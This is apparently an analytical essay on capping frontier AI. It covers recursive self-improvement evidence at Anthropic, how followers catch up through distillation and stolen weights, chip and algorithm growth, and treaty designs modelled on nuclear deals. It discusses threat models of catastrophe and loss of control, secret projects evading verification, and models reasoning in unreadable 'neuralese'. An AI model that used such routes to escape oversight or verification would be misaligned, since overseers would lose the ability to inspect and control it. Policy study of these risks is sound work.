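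Uranium enrichment speeds up near the end because there is less uranium-238 left to remove, and an engineer can calculate how much, whereas AI research speeds up because the AIs doing it get better, and nobody knows by how much. Suppose a developer breaks out from the Automated Coder with its chips fixed and the starting pace Gan chose. Under Gan's formula, reaching TED-AI would take 81 months if better AIs made research no faster, 32 months with his tenfold gain, and 17 months with a hundredfold gain.

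Gan's statement that the second half of the scale takes three months also depends on how he spaced the scale, because no measurement establishes the halfway point. The times between recognisable milestones are more meaningful. Uncertainty about how much the AIs help is therefore a better argument for a wide margin than the acceleration, which negotiators have already dealt with in the nuclear case. Doubt about Iran's advanced centrifuges left the 2020 estimates of its breakout time only three months apart, whereas the equivalent estimates for AI are years apart.

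### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Gan's tenfold gain applies to AIs more capable than today's. But there is growing evidence of how much current systems help, some of it from inside the companies.

Anthropic rates its research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts this work as led by Claude. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share was below 1% in February, that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that no task had reached AL5. Anthropic drew up its list of tasks from about 15,000 in its internal records for July. One Claude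 model investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another graded it. Because Claude models did the grading, the ratings may well be wrong, though grading errors seem unlikely to explain the whole rise.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably find these agents useful, but the figures do not measure how much the agents sped up research.

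People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are common but unreliable. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers early in 2026. The workers reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast, but METR (2026) gave reasons to doubt that the gains were so large. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain with its Mythos Preview model in April. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In one influential 2025 experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

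Counting code is a way to estimate how much AI raises researchers' output without asking them for their opinion. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. Much depends on whether AI-written code is as concise and as useful as the code people wrote before.

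Even a large gain in productivity need not lead to runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would accelerate by itself, with chips and staff held constant. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is how much faster methods improve when research effort grows faster;
- the response of research effort to better AI;
- the response of AI capability to better methods.

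If the product is above one, each improvement leads to a larger improvement. The economists put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of methods and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better methods at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For the product to exceed one, research effort would then have to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for every extra point on the index.

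To estimate how close Anthropic was to the threshold, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of that period and accepted the reported fourfold speed-up at the end. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even with a fourfold figure they think is too high. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they believe the gain per point is rising. METR researchers who helped write the paper called the calibration very loose in a note on it (METR, 2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

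The strongest evidence so far came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

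METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster.

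Scores have jumped before for another reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People had found this new method. It cannot explain all of the rise at Anthropic, though, because reasoning models were already in use for much of METR's baseline period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation rests on only one year of faster progress.

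Anthropic largely accepts the finding. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier it had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already met it in July.

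### What could slow a breakout

Some sceptics accept that AI helps with research but expect the help to run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It may clear the low branches very quickly and leave people to reach the rest. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made 82 improvements, which together cut the training time by a factor of 33, and each further 1% had taken them roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models the optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The stronger internal models in METR's November assessment may do better, but even these could not yet make the most important contributions to training on their own.

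Chips might limit a breakout more than Gan's formula implies. Some evidence suggests that methods improve by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large training runs and 1.5 for small ones. If new methods help only with more compute, a developer cut off from new chips would stall. In an extreme case described by Cunningham and colleagues, better methods stop helping altogether once they get too far ahead of the available compute. A breakout with fixed chips could then take far longer than 32 months, or fail. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger computers because they had ever larger computers. A ceiling that froze the supply of chips would give researchers a reason to look for other methods.

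Human checking is a weaker obstacle. The Decoder, covering Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself, reported that human review of code had become the company's new bottleneck. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even instant AI could make the whole process only ten times faster. A company has good reasons to keep that review, but a government racing to finish before others could respond might drop much of it and accept a greater risk of losing control of the result.

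Gan's formula assumes that better AI makes progress accelerate even when the number of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggested that this was not yet happening, and METR's later finding concerns a company that was still adding chips. A breakout of 18 months or less from the Automated Coder is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out one of several years. To narrow the range, the economists ask AI companies to publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AIs, and what share of technical advances the AIs produce. A treaty that set its ceiling by breakout time would need to give inspectors as much data on AI companies as they had on Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

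## How followers catch up with a leader that has stopped

Breakout time describes a single developer at the ceiling. A ceiling that lasts for years would also increase the number of developers there, because the leaders would stop first and followers would have time to catch up. Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stopped.

### From a few leaders to many

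Davidson's warning about dry tinder assumes that the leading companies reach the limit and stop, while the agreement lets everyone else advance to the same limit. It also assumes that the leaders' methods spread to the followers, who can then advance with fewer resources than the leaders needed. After some years, the number of developers one step below the superhuman threshold would have grown from two or three to many, and any of them could decide to take that step.

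Some ceilings would not stop the leader completely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a cap on training compute leaves developers free to improve their data and algorithms, so the best models would keep getting better while followers tried to catch up.

Whether followers may keep advancing depends on the terms of the treaty. A treaty could freeze every developer where it stood, preserving the gap between them, but a follower seems to have little reason to sign one. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A assumed that China would demand parity with American models, or at least the right to build up to it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A would deliberately let followers catch up, to spread power more widely.

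A country outside the agreement could catch up without violating it, and this could bring the agreement to an end. Finke supposes that China and the NATO members have signed and that a country well behind them then buys enough chips for a training run at the limit, which would put it roughly level with them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice to stay ahead. He also thinks a newcomer with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is one of the likelier grounds for ending such a treaty under international law, as a fundamental change of circumstances.

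Each additional developer raises the chance that at least one breaks out. Suppose each had a 2% chance of breaking out in any year, independently of the others. Over a five-year pause, the chance of at least one breakout would be 18% with two developers and 70% with twelve. Real developers would not act independently, since one breakout would give the rest a reason to follow. But a newcomer with few chips would take much longer to cross the ceiling than a leader would, so the 70% figure would overstate the danger from twelve developers of unequal strength.

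### How methods and models leak

Open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run and retrain, are the simplest way for followers to catch up. Plan A would forbid them near the ceiling, but if one follower released such a model anyway, it would bring everyone else up to its level.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs only paid access to the stronger model, not its weights. The owner can block customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, but it can't prevent distillation entirely while it has customers. A leader that had stopped training would still sell access, so distillation could continue throughout a pause.

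A follower that steals the leader's model weights gets the leader's capabilities without having to develop them. According to a RAND Corporation report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights unless governments help.

Staff take their skills with them when they change employers. The Economist gave an example from the chip industry in July 2026, which a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters had reported that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype of such a machine in 2025. It had not yet produced a working chip, which the Chinese government wanted by 2028. ASML said it could not control where former employees worked, although it had won some court cases over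 stolen trade secrets.

Plan A would open the last channel deliberately. A METR researcher, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes "total research transparency", under which everyone could see roughly anything a company's researchers could see, including training code, model designs and the curves that relate performance to scale, and could run any experiment the researchers could run. Only the weights, customers' data and a little other sensitive information would stay closed, and even the company's own researchers could not view the weights directly. Outsiders, including rival companies, could then spot a dangerous practice as it happened, which they cannot do when a company's lawyers decide what to release. But the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China, and the researcher expects governments to settle for a narrower system of outside audits.

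Another reader objected that this transparency is close to the opposite of protecting research from hackers, and that nobody could take the methods back once they were public. A third worried that people would use published techniques to upgrade existing open-weight models. The AI Futures Project answers that companies will spend less on new algorithms if they must give them away, so progress will come mostly from added chips, which inspectors can count. One of the scenario's authors has since conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulation rather than transparency.

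Of these channels, distilled outputs and stolen weights bring a follower to about the leader's level, while methods and experienced staff also help it go further. Total transparency would therefore shorten both catch-up time and breakout time.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since the best closed models got the scores that the best open models, or the best Chinese models, get now. *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, also gives separate measurements for particular skills.

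| Comparison | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general index | Published October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture-assembly photos | Published September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | Published October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
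| Chinese and American models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The Chinese average includes some older, wider gaps. Chinese companies made the highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026, so their lag on the general index was probably nearer four months than seven by then. The cyber figure is more relevant to a ceiling because it measures a dangerous skill. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

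Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, however, called the performance gap between the two countries "effectively closed", as reported by Business Today (2026). Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and the lead had switched several times since early 2025. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The two sources measured the gap differently, and a few per cent on a benchmark can still take months to make up. Measuring the lead in months is more useful here, because a ceiling's designers need to know how long followers would take to catch up.

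The true lag may be longer than the index suggests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from the testing, because people who run private benchmarks on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. Most of these findings fall within a lag of four to eight months, which the AI Futures Project also assumes. However, all the measurements compare released models, so they leave out any lead companies hold in unreleased ones.

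### Twelve months from a six-month lead

None of these lags is a catch-up time, because the leader was moving when Epoch AI measured them. Gan works out what happens when it stops. A follower in his model advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, which he calls *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *d*, of whatever gap is left. If *G* is the gap, then:

speed of catching up = a + d × G

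While the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to copy and moves fast. As it closes, there is less left to copy, and in the end only the follower's own research remains. Solving the equation for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / d

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, or d × G / a. If a follower is six months behind, diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month, and *u* is 3.9, the follower catches up in ln(1 + 3.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months. It covers 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six.

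The 12 months are an assumption, though. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example and calculated how much diffusion they imply. With a constant pace of research, diffusion must supply 80% of the follower's initial progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight. His full model, in which chips and AI also speed up the research, gives 81% for the six-month case. Nobody has measured the real share. The next table applies the constant-pace formula to the lags that Epoch AI found.

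| Measured lag | No diffusion | Diffusion supplies 50% | Diffusion supplies 80% | Diffusion supplies 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 19 months | 28 months | 36 months |

Followers who copy more take longer to catch up because the table holds the lag constant. Of two followers equally far behind, the one that relied more on copying has weaker research of its own, so it loses more when the leader stops producing anything new. For any particular follower, more diffusion still shortens the time. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion lengthens catch-up from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it only to 13.5. If publishing everything doubled the rate of diffusion in the constant-pace example, the follower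 would catch up in about eight months.

Followers with more chips catch up sooner. Gan keeps the lag at six months and shifts the follower from copying towards its own research:

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Speed of own research, relative to the leader's | Research compute this implies, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 2% | 12.0 months |
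| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months |

The compute column is based on Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and on the further assumption that compute alone explains the difference in speed. A follower with as much compute as the leader repeats the leader's last six months of research in less than six months, because it has more chips now than the leader had then. In Gan's main example, a six-month lead lasts 12 months, which implies that the follower has only about a fiftieth of the leader's research compute. A rival with half of the leader's research compute would need six months, and one with a fifth would need seven and a half.

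A follower that catches up with a stopped leader does not necessarily cross the threshold first. In the main example, the follower overtakes a leader that pauses for three years, but then it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts and reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. A leader that slowed down instead of stopping could stay ahead of this follower by using only about 0.9% of its compute for capability research. A leader would have neither advantage over a rival with the same number of chips, which could keep up with it even at full speed.

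### What the spread of nuclear technology shows

Nuclear technology has spread through published research, trained staff, sales and theft. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of the atom through an international agency, which became the IAEA. Under its Atoms for Peace policy, the United States declassified research, trained foreign scientists and helped dozens of countries acquire research reactors. India built a reactor with Canadian help and American heavy water, extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel using a method American scientists had published, and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

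Most countries that received nuclear technology never tried to build a bomb, and sharing it gave inspectors a reason to visit their reactors. Plan A offers followers a similar bargain. But sharing also left many countries with reactors and trained physicists that a later government could use to pursue a bomb. Iran's first research reactor, which started up in 1967, came from the United States.

Theft helped Pakistan most. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. His network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 but did not begin enriching on an industrial scale until 2007. Libya bought thousands of parts and a weapon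 design, but had only a few small test cascades when it gave up its programme in December 2003. The buyers' own engineering ability evidently mattered a great deal.

In a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi attributed such delays to the tacit knowledge that designing nuclear weapons depends on, the judgment that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, yet it needed almost six years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test in 1952. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and still took four years after the war to test one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped practising and training successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make such weapons.

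In 2014 Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, found that small teams in several countries had built basic but usable centrifuges without much foreign help, and concluded that export controls could not be relied on to stop a determined state. An earlier case supports him. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a Soviet prisoner, reproduced the design with a small group at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960, largely from memory. Kemp's conclusion is compatible with the argument about tacit knowledge, because the need for such knowledge delays a programme without preventing it, and a simple centrifuge requires less of it than a weapon does.

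In AI, the need for tacit knowledge makes it harder for followers to go past the ceiling than to reach it. Training a frontier model still takes experienced people, and they would lose some of their skill during a long halt, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of weapons designers. But running an already trained model takes much less skill, so stolen weights would be useful far sooner than stolen centrifuge drawings were. And if an AI can automate machine-learning engineering, anyone who copies its weights also gets much of the engineers' know-how. The chip industry looks more like the nuclear case, since even former ASML engineers had not yet produced a working chip on their prototype.

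### The comparison that matters

One critic of the AI Futures Project wrote that if the deal collapsed, the world would have gone from "Anthropic might create ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to dozens of labs that might. Another argued that governments can watch two frontier labs, would struggle with a dozen on three continents, and could not control thousands of companies with large data centres.

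A reader asked why Plan A has a secret Chinese project taking more than ten years to do about one year's work. The reply was that the project has few chips. Its computing power equals about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, against about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of them doing AI research. Another reply, to the worry that the United States would have used up its lead, was that by 2040 lie detectors and better verification technology would give great confidence that no secret project existed. Neither reply covers the dozens of companies that would have licensed data centres when the deal ended. For those, according to Antoine Buteau's summary, Plan A relies on the parties disabling or destroying data centres before anyone could use them to try to build superintelligence. That could work between two governments that can each destroy the other's data centres. It would be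 much harder with companies spread over many countries, especially if some of those countries had taken no part in the deal's collapse.

The world after a ceiling should be compared with what would have happened without one, not with the world on the day the ceiling began, as the critics do. In Plan A's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. By the time a ceiling had produced dozens of threshold developers, an uncontrolled race would already have produced at least one superintelligence. The METR researcher on Planned Obsolescence notes that, in such a race, a small lead could quickly grow into an overwhelming one. The number of developers just below the threshold would then hardly matter. If the lead did not grow that way, followers four to fourteen months behind would probably cross the threshold soon after the leader, and superhuman AI would have spread to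 them too.

In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause depends on what happens to those followers. The main version assumes that all danger ends once one country reaches TED-AI, for instance because it stops the other. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 80% with a race and 7% with a two-year mutual pause. If the follower instead finishes its own development, the chance with the same pause is 79%. These figures are illustrative, since Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's guess that a race is 75% likely to end in catastrophe. But they suggest that a pause gains little unless shared safety research makes the followers safe too or something stops them. The case for publishing safety methods is therefore stronger than the case for publishing everything.

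Diffusion is a bigger drawback for Plan A when the plan is compared with other ceilings. Another reader proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, including the factories and ASML's most advanced machines, and estimated that rebuilding it and training frontier AIs again would take 10 to 20 years. Followers would then have the methods but not the chips. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had many. The proposal would also give up most of the AI labour that Plan A would use on alignment.

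## Why the time left shrinks while a ceiling holds

A ceiling that stops AI systems from becoming more capable does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding cheaper ways to train models. A developer that obeys every rule may therefore need less time each year to cross the ceiling. The nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the country's breakout time from shrinking for about a decade by limiting the number of centrifuges and restricting research on better ones, but it began to break down within three years. Plan A would let chips accumulate, along with published training methods that regulators had banned from use.

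### More chips, same gap

In Gan's main example, a leader and a follower pause together, with the follower six months behind. Both stop capability research, so tests of their models would show the same gap throughout the pause, but each side's computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after a year of compliance, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

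After two years the follower has sixteen times as many chips, which under Gan's square-root rule makes its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, which extra chips do not speed up. Catch-up time shrinks faster for rivals that do more of their own research. The table gives Gan's results in months.

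| Time since the pause began | Catch-up time, main example | Catch-up time, follower with the leader's compute | Breakout time from Automated Coder to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.4 | 18.0 |
| One year | 8.6 | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| Two years | 5.7 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

If the pause lasted five years, as Plan A's does, the same formula would give a breakout time of about one month. But that assumes chips double every six months for all five years, a thousandfold increase. The AI Futures Project expects much slower growth during its pause. In its figures, which Forethought quotes, the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034. Five years at the slower rates would multiply the chips by 3 to 32 and, under the square-root rule, research speed by about 2 to 6. The time left would still shrink, but by far less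 than Gan's growth rate implies.

In his dry-tinder post for Forethought, Tom Davidson counts from 2030 and so includes the fast early growth. In his scenario, computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. Something that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Gan's square-root rule gives speed-ups of 10 and 100 instead, which would shorten the year to about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040.

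A reader of the Forethought post objected that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips will not make it finish sooner, and fitting a year's work into a day would mean avoiding almost every such delay. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but it matters much less for Gan's results, because a programme lasting several months has time for many week-long experiments.

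How much the extra chips matter also depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Davidson points out that if a race were 99% likely to end in extinction, running it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the chips built up during the pause could cause the explosion that Plan A is meant to prevent.

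### Methods that need less computing

Gan's breakout times shrink only because of chips, since he assumes that both sides stop capability research during the pause. If training methods kept improving, a developer that broke out would also need less computing to reach a given capability.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of about fivefold down to 1.8-fold. Other estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. These differences compound quickly. The table shows how many times less computing a developer would need to train the same model.

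| Yearly gain | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2 | 8 | 58 |
| 3-fold | 9 | 243 | 59,000 |
| 10-fold | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives one of the larger figures, growth of about tenfold a year, but this is for effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better methods. It also estimates that, once AI has automated AI research, methods could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching their limits. At threefold a year, that would take 13 to 34 years, so methods could keep improving throughout a five-year pause.

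Progress during a pause would probably be slower than before it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, restricting experiments would slow most of it. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

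Under Plan A a defector would also have the published methods that regulators had banned, and Davidson notes that it could adopt them all almost at once. A developer that broke out in the fifth year of a pause could therefore start with five years of other people's improvements.

### Capping or destroying chips

If the number of chips stopped growing, Gan's catch-up time would stop falling. Slowing the growth would help less. If the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, the initial catch-up time would rise only from 12 to 13.3 months, although it would also fall more slowly afterwards.

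A cap would have to cover chip factories and chip design as well as data centres. Plan S, the AI Futures Project's sketch of a long shutdown, lets factories keep expanding slowly. A reader pointed out that if chips kept getting better and more numerous, development would go much faster when the shutdown ended.

Davidson would start with a ban on new data centres and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. He admits that this has a safety drawback. A very large model can do its reasoning in text that people can read, but getting the same ability from fewer chips may mean using smaller models that reason in internal numbers people cannot read, sometimes called neuralese. Better software would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing legitimate software to run badly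 on any hardware a secret project is likely to have.

A cap would also give up much of what Plan A offers. In the plan, the number of human-level AIs doubles once or twice a year, and the wealth they produce funds an income for people who have lost their jobs. With a fixed number of chips, there would be far fewer AIs to work on alignment and much less money to share.

Destroying chips, and the factories that make them, would lengthen breakout time much more. Scher and colleagues say a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. But it would also make any hidden chips much more valuable. In Plan A's world of 2029, with the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, a hidden 100,000 would be one part in 2,000, and that share would shrink every year as the legal stock grew. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same 100,000 might be the most powerful AI computer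 in the world.

One of the scenario's authors described how this could go wrong. By 2040 the economy has recovered from the loss of the chip industry, but talks about restarting AI development still haven't produced an agreement. Meanwhile, a secret project with 100,000 chips has made its methods 10 to 100 times better since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that.

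Whether dismantling the industry would be better than Plan A depends partly on how many chips governments would fail to find. If they expected to miss 100,000, they would be safer keeping a large, audited stock and not letting it grow. Breakout time would then not fall much further, and hidden chips would remain a small share of the total. One commenter guessed that heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting research continue could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

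### Banning research that makes training cheaper

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is the strictest detailed proposal to combine compute caps with a research ban. They describe it as more permissive than decommissioning chips and chip factories, because companies could keep running existing models.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Further training of models that existed before the agreement is capped at 10^23, so that developers cannot use old models to get around the ban. Some open-weight models from 2025 already used more training compute than the main cap allows, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have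 to keep it in a monitored facility.

The two limits work together, because sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to do 10^24 operations, too slow to be a practical way of cheating. But if methods improved threefold a year, the same machines could train an equally capable model in eight months a year from now, in under three months two years from now, and in three days five years from now. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, the machines would still need about three months after five years. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations in about three hours even with today's methods, so the limits also depend on finding large stocks of chips.

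Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Besides steady gains, they worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, which might come with little warning. They also worry about approaches other than today's neural networks that might need far less computing. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only techniques on an approved list, since an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

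Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that this ban might have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

It would also be hard to decide which research to ban. A critic of Plan A's regulation of algorithms imagined an Indian company publishing a training dataset meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. In this scenario, some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. They write to the American regulator, which is already dealing with complaints about bias, persuasive AIs and data centres that harm fish. Iran's research on centrifuges was easier to police because the nuclear deal named the permitted centrifuge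 models and inspectors could count the machines.

Breakout time could fall even if the research ban worked perfectly. Under the draft, authorities would track new chips as factories make them but would not stop production, so the number of chips available for a breakout could keep rising. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips already make breakout time too short. They rely on verification and governments' willingness to enforce the agreement.

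### Lowering the ceiling

When methods improve despite a ban, the authorities can lower the limit. If methods improved threefold a year, the authorities would have to cut a compute cap to a third of its level every year to keep it equally strict. After five years the draft's limit of 10^24 operations would have to be about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which monitoring now begins. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. So lowering the limit can deal with an occasional leak or breakthrough, but it cannot replace a ban on research.

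The draft includes an emergency procedure for this. The head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the definition of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days. To continue, it would need approval from an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China and could act only if both agreed. Either government could therefore let an emergency cut lapse, and the one whose companies would lose more from it would be tempted to do so.

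The September 2026 proposal for a ceiling based on breakout time would instead require deleting the strongest permitted model after a method leaks. Companies facing the loss of their best product would argue that the leaked method made little difference. The rule might encourage leaks, because a company without a top model would lose nothing if its rivals had to delete theirs.

Governments could also respond to a shrinking window by restarting development earlier, as Gan suggests, though that would mean less safety research. In his illustrative calculations, which assume that the danger ends once one country reaches TED-AI, the chance of catastrophe is 27% after a 12-month mutual pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months.

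### Making new chips destructible

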